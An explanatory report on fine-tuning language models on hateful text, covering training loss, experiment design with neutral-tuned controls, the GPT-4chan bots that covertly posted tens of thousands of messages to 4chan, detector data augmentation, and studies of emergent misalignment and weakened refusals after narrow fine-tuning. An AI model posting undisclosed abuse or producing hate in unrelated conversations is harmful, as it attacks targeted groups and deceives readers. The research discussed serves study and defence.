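# Hateful text generation in fine-tuned language models: how it is induced, controlled and evaluated

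## What fine-tuning is and how these experiments are set up

Hateful text attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a religion, an ethnicity or a sex. Language models acquire some ability to generate it from the web text on which developers train them, and most developers then try to suppress that ability. Fine-tuning is the further training of a working model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Some researchers deliberately fine-tune a model on abusive text to study what changes and whether a countermeasure can undo the change. How much such an experiment can establish depends heavily on what the researchers decide before training: which model to start from, what to count as hateful, and which other models to compare with the fine-tuned one.

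### Next-token prediction and the training loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary as the possible next one, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

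Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, so that real text becomes more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of T tokens it is the average negative log-probability:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) is the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. Suppose the context is "The soup is" and the training text continues with two tokens, "very hot". The model gives "very" a probability of 0.5 and, after "very", gives "hot" a probability of 0.2. Using natural logarithms, the loss is (0.69 + 1.61) / 2, or about 1.15. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.5, the loss drops to (0.22 + 0.69) / 2, or about 0.46. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of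 zero.

According to Jurafsky and Martin, fine-tuning can simply continue this procedure, as if the new texts came at the end of the original training data. When the new texts are pairs of a prompt and a response, trainers usually compute the loss only on the response tokens and use the prompt as context (*The Craft of Post-Training*, No Starch Press, 2026).

Nothing in the formula refers to hate. A model trained on abusive forum posts gets a lower loss for predicting the insults, but also for predicting the spelling, the typical length of a post, the topics and the habit of replying to a quoted line. The probabilities also depend on context, so training raises the probability of abuse after the kind of text that preceded abuse in the corpus. The loss on that corpus doesn't show what the model will write when someone asks it for a recipe, so researchers have to test that separately.

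Full fine-tuning may change every weight in the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources. It keeps each original weight matrix W frozen, trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, and adds their product BA to W. Subtracting BA recovers the original weights, which makes it easy to compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

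### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model is a language model that has been through only its first, very large round of training on general text. It continues whatever text it receives. In an example from RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a base model given the words "The capital of the United States is" keeps writing until it produces an end-of-text marker or reaches its length limit. If it receives a question, it may answer it or may write more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web.

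Developers turn a base model into an assistant in two further stages. Instruction tuning trains it, with the same loss, on instructions paired with suitable responses. Preference alignment then takes two responses to the same prompt and trains the model towards the one people have marked as better. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a user asks how to embezzle money. In the preferred response, the model refuses because embezzlement is a felony, and in the rejected one, it begins to explain how. Much of a model's tendency to refuse comes from this preference stage. This report uses "instruction-tuned" for any model that has had such assistant training, whether or not it included the preference stage.

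*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of four small open models on 2,400 prompts. A thousand of the prompts were a random sample from a standard collection, another thousand came from its most toxic end, and 400 concerned race, age, gender or religion. An automatic classifier flagged as toxic 5.0% of the outputs from the base version of Google's Gemma-2B and 1.1% from the instruction-tuned version. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 7.8% and 4.1%. The overall rate fell for all four models. Llama-2-7B's fell from 9.2% to 6.3%, but its rate on the gender prompts, of which there were only 100, rose from 7% to 15%.

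The starting model therefore determines what training on hateful text can change. A base model has little trained restraint to lose, so a rise in hateful output mostly reflects what it learned from the new text. In an instruction-tuned model, the same rise could come from learning to write hateful text, from becoming less likely to refuse requests, or from both.

### Hate speech, toxicity and profanity

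Studies in this field use several terms for bad language, and do not always define them the same way. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of tests for hate speech detectors, defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for being part of that group. Its protected characteristics include age, disability, gender identity, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation. Toxicity is broader. Perspective, a widely used commercial classifier, defines a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion, whoever its target is. Profanity refers only to the use of swear words.

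The three overlap but are not the same, and *HateCheck* includes tests that show the differences. One test contains hateful sentences that demean a group by implication, without slurs or swear words, for instance by declaring its members unfit for ordinary human company. Another contains harmless swearing, such as a person cursing because they left their keys at home. A third contains insults and threats against an individual for reasons unrelated to any group, which are toxic by Perspective's definition but are not hate speech. Röttger and colleagues also count abuse of a profession as non-hateful, since professions are not protected groups. They do the same for a sentence that quotes hate speech to condemn it, even though most of its words may be hateful.

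A hate-tuned model may well produce all of this at once, and a count of swear words would miss the first case and flag the second. Studies also use "toxicity" to mean different things. In the classifier that Hawkins and colleagues used, it means abuse directed at group characteristics, which is close to what *HateCheck* calls hate speech. A percentage from their study therefore doesn't measure the same thing as one from a study that used Perspective, even if both are labelled "toxic".

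### Three models and a fourth

The simplest experiment compares three models. The starting model is the model before the researchers train it on hateful text. The hate-tuned model is the starting model after fine-tuning on hateful or abusive text. The controlled model is one to which the researchers have applied a method for suppressing hateful output. All three receive the same prompts under the same generation settings, and the researchers count how often each produces hateful text.

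Suppose, with invented figures, that the starting model writes hateful text on 2% of prompts, the hate-tuned model on 30% and the controlled model on 6%. Comparing the starting model with the hate-tuned one gives the effect of the training, a rise of 28 points. Comparing the hate-tuned model with the controlled one gives the effect of the control, a fall of 24 points. Comparing the starting model with the controlled one, which is the easiest comparison to leave out, shows that 4 points of the rise remain. It can also show that the control went too far, if the controlled model now refuses harmless questions that the starting model answered. When a control acts during the hateful training itself, the controlled model is trained from the starting model on the same text as the hate-tuned one, and comparing the two is fair only if the control is the only difference.

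We cannot tell from these three models what caused the 28-point difference. The hate-tuned model was trained on hateful text, but it also went through one more round of training than the starting model, and extra training can matter a good deal even when the text is not hateful. Hawkins and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune each of six instruction-tuned models on Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. The share of flagged outputs rose in five of the six.

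| Model | Before tuning on Dolly | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.3% | 5.8% |

The statistical analysis found a credible difference for every model except Llama-2-7B. After harmless tuning, Gemma-2B had a higher rate than its base version (5.0%), so the extra training more than cancelled the developer's improvement. If the new text had been abusive, a reader who saw only the before and after figures would have attributed the whole increase to the abuse.

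The experiment therefore needs a fourth model, which is the starting model fine-tuned on neutral text of the same form and amount. If this model produced hateful text on 8% of prompts in the invented example, simple subtraction would attribute 6 of the 28 points to fine-tuning itself and 22 to the hateful content. It would also change how we judge the control, because the controlled model's 6% would be lower than the rate after harmless training.

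Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used an early version of this design in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They further trained copies of GPT-2, a base model from OpenAI, on either the toxic or the non-toxic part of a collection of web text. For non-toxic prompts, they estimated the chance that Perspective would score at least one of 25 continuations as toxic. It was 48% for the original GPT-2, 77% for the copy trained on toxic text and 23% for the copy trained on non-toxic text. Since toxicity fell in the second copy, further training alone cannot explain the rise in the first. Harmless text lowered toxicity here but raised it in most of the models that Hawkins and colleagues tested. A likely reason is that fine-tuning weakened those models' assistant training, which GPT-2 never had, but the two studies also differ in their data and classifiers. The effect of neutral tuning on one model is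 a poor guide to its effect on another, so each experiment needs to measure it separately.

It is hard to give the hateful and neutral sets the same form. If the hateful set consists of short forum replies and the neutral set of encyclopedia articles, the two models will differ in register (the variety of language used in a setting) as well as in hatefulness. The closest match in the literature involves profanity rather than hateful text. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, an online forum post, describes an experiment in which a second model rewrote a model's answers about encyclopedia topics, adding heavy swearing but keeping the facts. One copy of the starting model was trained on the plain answers and another on the profane ones. The match was imperfect because filtering removed many of the profane answers, while their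 plain originals stayed in the other set. The two copies still differed clearly. The profane copy was mostly crude and occasionally malicious, while the plain copy gave no malicious answers.

Hateful text can't be rewritten as neatly into a harmless version, because removing the hate removes most of what the text says. Researchers can still choose comparison text that matches its source, length, layout and number of tokens, such as inoffensive posts from the same kind of forum. Tuning another copy of the model on rude posts that target no group would help to separate the effects of hate from those of general abusiveness. Training settings have to match too. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) reports that the breadth of harmful behaviour after one kind of fine-tuning varied with the rank, or size, of the LoRA matrices, so the effect of a difference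 in rank between two models could be mistaken for an effect of their data.

### What "hateful" can mean as a result

Even with all four models in place, the sentence "the model became hateful" can describe three different findings.

The mildest form of hateful generation is imitation, in which the model receives text that looks like a hostile forum thread and continues in the same style. One would expect this of GPT-4chan, a 2022 model whose maker fine-tuned it on posts from an anonymous message board, but ordinary models do it too. In *Decoding Hate*, Piot and Parapar (2024) sent hateful messages to a range of models with no instruction attached. A classifier marked 68% of Llama 2's replies on one collection of messages as hateful, against 5% of GPT-4's. Vicuna, a model built on Llama 2, went from 17% on that collection to 37% on another that contained more slurs and slang, and Piot and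 Parapar suspect that the vocabulary itself elicited similar language. These results show that a model can continue in a hateful style when given hateful text, but not what it does without such a prompt.

The second finding is compliance, meaning that the model writes hateful text when a user asks for it outright. This measure shows whether fine-tuning has weakened the starting model's refusals. Comparison with the neutral-tuned model is essential here, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals too. A model can become much more compliant and still be civil to users who don't ask for hateful text.

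The most serious finding is that a model produces hateful text in unrelated conversations. There is a precedent for this. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on deliberately insecure computer code, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extends that work. This is emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the resulting behaviours included "rampant sexism", although the training task was writing bad code.

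Test prompts vary in how closely they relate to the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test prompt lay from the centre of the harmful training data in the starting model's internal representation. Prompts closer to the centre tended to produce more harmful answers after training. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). A claim that a model fine-tuned on hateful text produces hate unprompted is therefore hard to assess without the test prompts. For example, a question about immigration policy may be closer to the abusive posts in the training data than a question about soup.

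## Deciding whether to train a hateful model

Even when an experiment is well designed, researchers still have to decide whether to run it. A hateful model can produce abuse easily and in any quantity, and the people who read it may never have agreed to. Most of the arguments for and against such work came up in a June 2022 dispute about GPT-4chan.

### The GPT-4chan case

Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning GPT-J, a freely available base model. He trained it on about 134.5 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages are common. According to Andrey Kurenkov's account in The Gradient (2022), the work took about three months. Kilcher at first planned a paper on whether the board's users could tell the model from a person, but he dropped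 the idea.

Kilcher put the model on the board anyway. The Next Web reports that one bot posted for 48 hours and that nine others ran alongside it for the last 24. Kilcher did not tell users that a program was writing the posts. The bots wrote about 15,000 posts in a day, more than 10% of the board's traffic. He then made some changes and ran them for another day, and by the end they had written over 30,000 posts in about 7,000 threads. Users became suspicious, though some suspected a government agent or a team of people. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reports that the bots' empty posts gave them away. Real users often post a picture without any text, and the model had learned to leave the text blank but couldn't attach a picture.

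On 3 June Kilcher published a video about the project and released the trained weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, along with code for running the model and a web page where anyone could try it. He withheld the code for the bots. Hugging Face at first left the model available but disabled the feature for trying it on the site. It then rushed out a system for restricting access, and soon afterwards stopped downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had put copies elsewhere. In *Conditions for availability*, a discussion on the model's page, a staff member explained that Hugging Face would block the model indefinitely because it had found no licence or access system that would confine it to research. The staff member added that Kilcher had contacted the company a few weeks before the release, and that it should have asked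 him to wait.

On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich, a computer scientist and a political scientist at Stanford, circulated an open letter titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". The letter called the deployment a clear example of irresponsible practice and said of Kilcher that "his actions deserve censure", as quoted in AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. By 5 July 360 people had signed it, including Kurenkov. Most were from universities and technology companies.

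### Training, posting and release

Kilcher did three things that raise different problems, though much of the dispute treated them as a single act. He trained a model on hateful text, had it post to people who didn't know what they were reading, and gave the weights to anyone who wanted them. Critics mostly agreed about the posting but much less about the training and the release.

Few people objected to training the model. In *Decision to Post*, the first complaint on the model's page, KCramer could understand building a model from 4chan data and testing its truthfulness, but not letting it write 30,000 unfiltered posts. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, agreed in the same thread that there was nothing wrong with making and testing such a model. According to the letter, someone could also make a reasonable case for training on toxic speech,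 for example to detect it. Liang wrote separately that there are "legitimate and scientifically valuable reasons" for such training, in a post that Vee (2022) lists as a source in *Automated Trolling*. However, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that the company did not support the training or the experiments, although he thought the field could learn something from testing the model.

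The posting drew the heaviest criticism. Oakden-Rayner described it as an experiment on people without their knowledge or consent, on a forum used by many minors and by members of the groups the posts attacked. She said no research ethics board would have approved it. Delangue called it "pretty bad and inappropriate", and it was the main criticism in the letter. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, argued that the bots had reinforced the board's views and might have pushed someone further towards extremism. Vee points out that the deception broke standards that university review boards routinely apply, but Kilcher worked outside any institution, so no board had authority over him.

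Opinion on the release was more mixed. Oakden-Rayner wanted researchers to be able to use the model, but only after registering, describing their project and signing an agreement, as some medical data collections require. Another commenter on the model's page thought Hugging Face's first precaution, disabling the feature for trying the model, missed the main danger because it only stopped people from generating messages one at a time, while anyone with the weights could still generate thousands automatically. The Algorithmic Bridge thought comparing such a model with existing ones could be a fruitful experiment, but it also objected to publishing the model, because that meant losing control over its use. The letter made no separate argument about the weights.

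Dustin Tran, a senior research scientist at Google Brain, also opposed the model's "unrestricted deployment", but he objected to the letter. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes him as saying that a condemnation aimed at one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" and that more civil and practical responses must exist. His objection doesn't challenge the letter's judgement of the posting, but it raises the question of what a letter can achieve. Vee notes that a few hundred researchers with institutional posts were addressing a far larger number of people who work with free models and data, and she doubts whether they all form one community with shared rules. An access system like the one Hugging Face built during the dispute at least affects people who never read the letter.

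### Kilcher's defence and the truthfulness score

Kilcher called the project a prank. He argued that bots and vile language are normal on the board, so the posts had changed little for its users beyond making them wonder about a stranger from the Seychelles, whose flag the first bot displayed. He also asked his critics to name a concrete harm that GPT-4chan had caused and that GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words could not have. Kurenkov compared this demand to releasing a malware toolkit and declaring it safe a few days later because nobody had yet reported an attack. Neither side measured any effect on the board's users, and even a small effect would not answer the complaint about consent.

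Kilcher also claimed in his video that fine-tuning on 4chan makes a model measurably more truthful. His evidence was that GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3, a larger model from OpenAI, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to test whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

The details of the test undermine that reading. Kurenkov explains in The Gradient that all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version because the questions target false beliefs that models learn from the web. If guessing would score 25% and GPT-J scored 20% (invented figures), any further training that weakens what GPT-J has learned would tend to raise its score towards 25%, even if the new text contains nothing true. In another version of the test, models write their own answers, and an answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so an irrelevant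 reply can pass. A language model grades these answers, and its training data probably contained little that resembled GPT-4chan's output.

The score is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4chan is more truthful than other models, and better evidence that TruthfulQA is a weak measure of truthfulness. Vee regards exposing this weakness as a legitimate contribution to research. Kilcher later said that this had been his point. Kurenkov could find no place where Kilcher had presented the result that way, but Mellor and The Next Web both report that Kilcher acknowledged the benchmark's shortcomings. A comparison with a copy of GPT-J fine-tuned on neutral text would have shown whether the content of the 4chan posts affected the score.

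### Generating data for hate speech detectors

People who defend training hateful models for safety research usually want to produce examples for hate speech detectors, test methods of control, or study how hateful behaviour arises inside a model. The first of these uses has the most direct evidence supporting it.

Human-labelled collections of hate speech are small, and detectors trained on one often fail on another. In *Towards Hate Speech Detection at Large via Deep Generative Modeling*, Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2020) tried to enlarge five of them with generated text. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 for each collection, one on the hateful examples and one on the harmless ones. They had all ten models write short messages, used a separate classifier to discard those that didn't fit their intended label, and kept a million. They trained detectors on each original collection, with and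 without the generated messages, and tested them on human-labelled examples held back from training.

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful, recall is the share of hateful texts that the detector flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Each cell shows the score without the generated messages, then with them.

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five collections combined | 0.895 → 0.718 | 0.433 → 0.642 | 0.584 → 0.678 |
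| Trained on one collection, tested on another (average of ten pairs) | 0.539 → 0.559 | 0.151 → 0.429 | 0.168 → 0.470 |

On the combined collections, the detector caught many more hateful messages, but the share of flagged messages that were harmless rose from about one in ten to more than one in four. Wullach and colleagues accept this trade-off because moderators can check flagged messages, while nobody will look for the ones the detector misses. The gain was larger on unfamiliar collections, where the original detectors found only 15% of the hateful text on average. However, the average covers ten of the twenty possible pairs of training and test collections, and recall fell in both pairs that used one particular collection for training.

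The generated labels were also unreliable. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 messages and judged only 65% of those labelled hateful to be hateful. At that rate, roughly 175,000 of the 500,000 messages labelled hateful are mislabelled, which may explain some of the added false alarms.

Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, repeated the work with three stronger detectors built on pretrained language models. Adding 240,000 generated messages raised the detectors' average F1 on the same collections by 10.1%, 13.2% and 3.1%. These are relative gains, so a 10% improvement takes a detector from 0.60 to 0.66. Adding human-labelled examples from the other four collections, usually about 80,000 of them, helped less than adding 10,000 generated messages. This does not show that generated text is better than real text in general, because the generated messages imitated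 the collection used for testing, while the human-labelled examples came from collections with different topics.

The same study reports gains of 6.7% to 31.7% for detectors trained on four collections and tested on the fifth. For one of the five, all three detectors' published scores before augmentation are identical to their scores in the within-collection test. This is probably a copying error, and it makes the averages less dependable. Wullach and colleagues think the benefit came mainly from a wider range of hateful vocabulary, and note that existing detectors still struggle with sarcasm and implied hate.

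Later results with generated data are uneven. *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection* (Casula and Tonelli, 2023) found that it did not reliably help and had an unpredictable effect on how much a detector depends on particular words. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula and Tonelli, 2024) reported that F1 rose by more than 10% for some kinds of hate, including hate based on origin, religion and disability. *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (Casula and Tonelli, 2025) found large differences between target groups, and that simpler ways of adding data could work better than language models.

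Training data for a hate speech detector also doesn't have to come from a hate-tuned model. In *Don’t Augment, Rewrite?*, Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli had an instruction-tuned model rewrite existing texts from abusive-language collections. A classifier trained on the rewritten texts did about as well as one trained on the originals, and sometimes better. Anyone planning to train a hateful generator purely for detector data therefore needs to explain why rewriting or a simpler method wouldn't be enough.

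### When only a hate-tuned model will do

Some uses depend on the model's probabilities and not on the text that it writes. Boing Boing (2022) quotes GPT-4chan's documentation, which proposes detecting toxicity by comparing how probable a text is under GPT-4chan and under GPT-J. In symbols, the score of a text x is

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{hate}}(x) - \log p_{\text{start}}(x)$$

where the first probability comes from the hate-tuned model and the second from the starting model. If the hate-tuned model makes a message 10,000 times as probable as the starting model does, the score is about 9.2 in natural logarithms. The documentation describes the first results as promising. A high score may reflect forum slang or favourite topics as well as hate, though, so a harmless post in the board's style could score highly too. An ordinary classifier might also do the same job, and then the hate-tuned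 model would be unnecessary.

The case for training a hateful model is stronger when the goal is to test controls. Finding out whether a method can remove hateful behaviour instilled by training requires a model trained to behave that way. So does studying which internal changes accompany the behaviour. Some researchers also use a hate-tuned model to make another model less toxic. In each of these cases, researchers can name a measurement they could not make without the hateful model, which they cannot do if they only want to see what happens.

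A less risky experiment may still answer the question. Wullach and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 764 million parameters, which is small by current standards. A small model is sensible for testing whether a control works at all, because the abuse it writes will be less convincing if the model leaks. But a control that works on a small model may fail on a larger one, so success on the small model can justify a test on a larger model but can't replace it.

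Researchers can answer some questions using outputs from existing models. Piot and Parapar found that ordinary models often answer hateful messages with hateful text, so a researcher who wants to test an output filter can collect hateful text from those models. These outputs would not help a researcher study the effect of hateful training, because the behaviour didn't come from a known change to the model.

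Researchers can also start with a less harmful trait than hate. The profanity experiment described earlier produced a clear change in behaviour without training on attacks against groups. Researchers could use a similar model to develop a control and move on to hateful text only once the control works on swearing. Success with swearing wouldn't show that the control works on hateful text, which may contain no swearing. But if the control failed, researchers would find out without having trained a hateful model.

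By this test, GPT-4chan's scientific claim is a weak justification for training the model. Kurenkov expects that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings would have raised its multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA even more than 4chan posts did. If he is right, Kilcher could have exposed the flaw in the benchmark with meaningless text.

### Who could be harmed

The people at greatest risk are those the model's output attacks, who have no part in the research. They come to harm if somebody posts the output or the model leaks. The simplest protection is to keep the model off live platforms. A containment plan can also limit who may run the model and where its weights are stored, require a log of its output, and set a date for deleting whatever the project no longer needs. Researchers can study a model's behaviour without posting its output to unsuspecting people. A study of how readers respond to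 machine-written hate would need volunteers who know what they may see, or at least a review board's approval to withhold that information.

Reading abuse for hours can distress annotators. One argument for generated data is that it reduces how much real abuse they have to label, but the generated text needs checking too. About a third of the supposedly hateful messages in Wullach and colleagues' sample were mislabelled, so somebody would have to read the whole collection to correct it. The researchers read the sample themselves and stopped at 1,000 messages. Evaluating a hate-tuned model also requires people to read abuse, because automatic scores need human checks.

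Researchers can limit annotators' exposure to hateful text by scoring all of it automatically and giving people only a sample large enough to estimate the scorer's errors. Annotators should know what the material contains before they accept the job, and they should be able to stop without losing pay. It is also reasonable to limit how much they read each day and to offer them support. Members of the targeted groups may recognise implied hate that others miss, but they would also be reading attacks on themselves, so it would be wrong to assign them the worst material by default.

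Publishing generated hateful text exposes more people to it. Wullach and colleagues printed a table of generated hateful messages in their 2020 paper. Casula and Tonelli opened their 2024 paper with a warning about offensive examples. A warning lets readers choose whether to read the examples, but describing the category would often be enough without including an example.

After Oakden-Rayner criticised the GPT-4chan project, strangers sent her transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. Anyone who publicises a hateful model to a large audience should expect some of that audience to harass the project's critics.

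Ethics review may not catch all of this. A board that protects human subjects would examine an experiment on forum users, and probably the treatment of annotators, but it might have much less to say about training a model on posts that are already public, or about who may download the result. Analytics India Magazine quotes Oakden-Rayner's call for Hugging Face, the hosting platform, to review the harm that models on its site might cause and to require approval and usage agreements for the dangerous ones. Platform review can also cover independent researchers, who have no university board. But it begins when somebody uploads a model, which is too late to influence the decision to train it.

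### Access to the weights, data and outputs

The weights, the training data and the generated text carry different risks, and researchers can decide separately whether to release each. A fixed set of outputs lets others check the scoring, but it can't generate new messages on demand. Releasing the training data exposes the people in it and lets others repeat the training. The weights allow unlimited generation, and once someone has a copy, the model's makers can no longer supervise its use. Kilcher let anyone download his model's weights, but researchers had to contact him for the logs of his bots' conversations.

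Earlier projects were more careful. Kurenkov lists four papers that generated hate speech to improve detection, including the first study by Wullach and colleagues, and says that none came with a model trained to generate it. Wullach and colleagues offered their million messages to researchers on request. Applicants for ToxiGen, a large machine-generated collection for training hate speech detectors, had to fill in a form, and its makers explained publicly why they thought the benefits outweighed the risk. Kurenkov concedes that all four papers still help would-be imitators by describing their methods.

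Kilcher defended the release mainly by arguing that others could make such a model anyway. GPT-J and the training data were both free, and he thought that the bot code, which he withheld, mattered more for spreading abuse. He accepted that additional information always has some effect but doubted that the effect was significant here. His argument has some merit. As Vee says, training such a model is not hard and takes less and less knowledge, so withholding one set of weights will not stop a capable and determined person.

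Kurenkov replies that releasing the model still makes abuse easier. A finished model saves an abuser the work of choosing data, training and checking the result, which matters most to people who can program but have never trained a model. He also takes the 1,400 downloads as proof that most users were not academics, but no one can tell from a download count who the users were or what they did.

The argument that anyone could make the model also weakens the case for releasing it. Kilcher said that open access would help research, and its main benefit is that researchers don't have to train the model themselves. If that saves too little work to matter to an abuser, it is hard to see why it should matter much to a researcher. A release that saves a lot of work helps both, but the host can at least try to tell them apart by screening requests for access. Screening is imperfect because applicants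 can lie or pass the weights on, which is why Hugging Face blocked access completely instead of restricting it.

A research group has more options than a public platform. It can run other people's tests on the model and return only the scores, or let named researchers use the model on the group's computers without giving them the weights. It can widen access later if these arrangements prove too narrow, but once it releases the weights, it can't recall the copies people have made. Copies of GPT-4chan remained in circulation after Hugging Face blocked the model.

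## What training on hateful text does to a model

Fine-tuning on abusive text can lead a model to imitate that text, write abuse on request, or produce it unprompted in conversations about something else. Imitation follows fairly directly from how training works. Researchers have often measured whether models comply with such requests, though mostly after fine-tuning on harmless text or bad advice. Nearly everything known about unprompted hate comes from models trained on insecure code or wrong advice, so applying it to models trained on hateful text involves some guesswork.

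### Imitation

Training lowers the loss by changing the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. For a single position in a text, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score z_j of token j is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - y_j$$

where p_j is the probability that the model gives the token, and y_j is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for every other token. Training moves each score against its derivative. If a post contains an insult to which the model gave a probability of 0.02, the derivative is −0.98, so the insult gets a strong push upwards and every other token gets a push downwards. At a probability of 0.9 the upward push is only about a tenth as strong. The biggest changes therefore come from text the model didn't expect, which in a hateful corpus probably includes slurs and forum slang.

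A model trained on hateful text can learn the writers' attitudes as well as their vocabulary, even though no single token represents an attitude. When a post shows that its writer despises a group, many later words become more or less likely, so a model can predict them better by representing the writer's attitude internally. Training strengthens that representation, and the model may then express the same attitude in polite words or about a group that the corpus rarely mentions.

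How far the attitude spreads depends on the prompt. As a simplification, imagine that a model treats every text as the work of either an abusive writer, A, or a civil one, C. The probability of a continuation x after a prompt c is then

$$p(x \mid c) = p(A \mid c)\,p(x \mid c, A) + p(C \mid c)\,p(x \mid c, C)$$

Suppose a model assigns a 10% probability to the writer being abusive after the opening of a forum thread, and 0.1% after a cooking question. Fine-tuning on hostile threads raises the first probability to 90%, which multiplies the odds by 81. If the model has learned only that forum threads are hostile, the probability after a cooking question stays at 0.1%. If it has learned that abusive writers are more common everywhere, the same increase in odds raises that probability to 7.5%. Both versions of the model have the same loss on the corpus because it contains no cooking questions,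 so the training data does not favour either one.

Real models seem to learn something in between. In the GPT-2 experiment by Gehman and colleagues, training on toxic web text made toxic continuations more common even after non-toxic prompts. But Li and colleagues found more harmful answers on prompts closer to the training data.

A fine-tuned model can also pick up the form of its training text. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned the large model DeepSeek-V3.1 on computer code and then asked it ordinary open-ended questions. It answered most of them with code, whether the training code was secure or not, and a judge could score only 18 of the 240 answers from the version trained on insecure code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained assistant models on raw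 web documents and found that the output often looked like web text and did not answer the question. A model trained on raw forum posts may likewise answer a question with text that reads like a post.

### Compliance

Even a small amount of fine-tuning on harmful examples can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in their review of earlier work in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Harmless examples can have a related effect, as the 2024 experiment with Dolly showed. Hawkins and colleagues also reported separate results for each kind of prompt, which show where toxic output rose. The table gives the share of toxic outputs before and after tuning for the 1,000 random text openings and the 1,000 with high scores for severe toxicity.

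| Model | Random | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.5% → 3.7% | 1.5% → 14.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.2% → 1.4% | 1.1% → 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% → 2.8% | 7.2% → 11.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.8% → 1.5% | 6.3% → 10.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2% → 1.4% | 6.8% → 11.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.8% → 2.5% | 7.8% → 8.0% |

Most of the increase came from the severe prompts. These are texts to continue, not requests, so the test doesn't measure refusal directly. Plausibly, assistant training had made the models less likely to continue in a toxic style, and tuning on Dolly weakened that effect. Some prompts about particular groups also drew more toxic output. Phi-3-mini's rate rose from 5% to 15% on gender and from 5% to 11% on religion, but Llama-3.1-8B's rate on religion fell from 9% to 6%. Each of these sets had only 100 prompts.

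Hawkins and colleagues could have missed large changes in the probability of toxic text because they took the most probable token at every step and stopped after 50 tokens. If the probability of a toxic continuation rose from 1% to 40% but a harmless one remained more probable, the toxic one would never appear in their results. They also examined versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other developers had tuned for Chinese and German. Toxicity rose in one and fell in the other, but neither change was statistically credible.

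Those models are now old. Domingues and colleagues tested larger and more recent ones, fine-tuning eight open models on thirteen datasets that cause broad misbehaviour, such as insecure code and wrong financial advice. They scored eight kinds of behaviour separately, among them abusive content and discrimination, and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. Since some behaviours were common even before fine-tuning, they expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to grow:

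$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

For example, a rise from 10% to 28% gives 0.18 / 0.90, or 0.2. The table shows the average over all thirteen datasets. The last column gives the change in each model's refusal rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Abusive content | Discrimination | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.644 | 0.698 | −6.3 |
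| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.311 | 0.333 | −4.1 |
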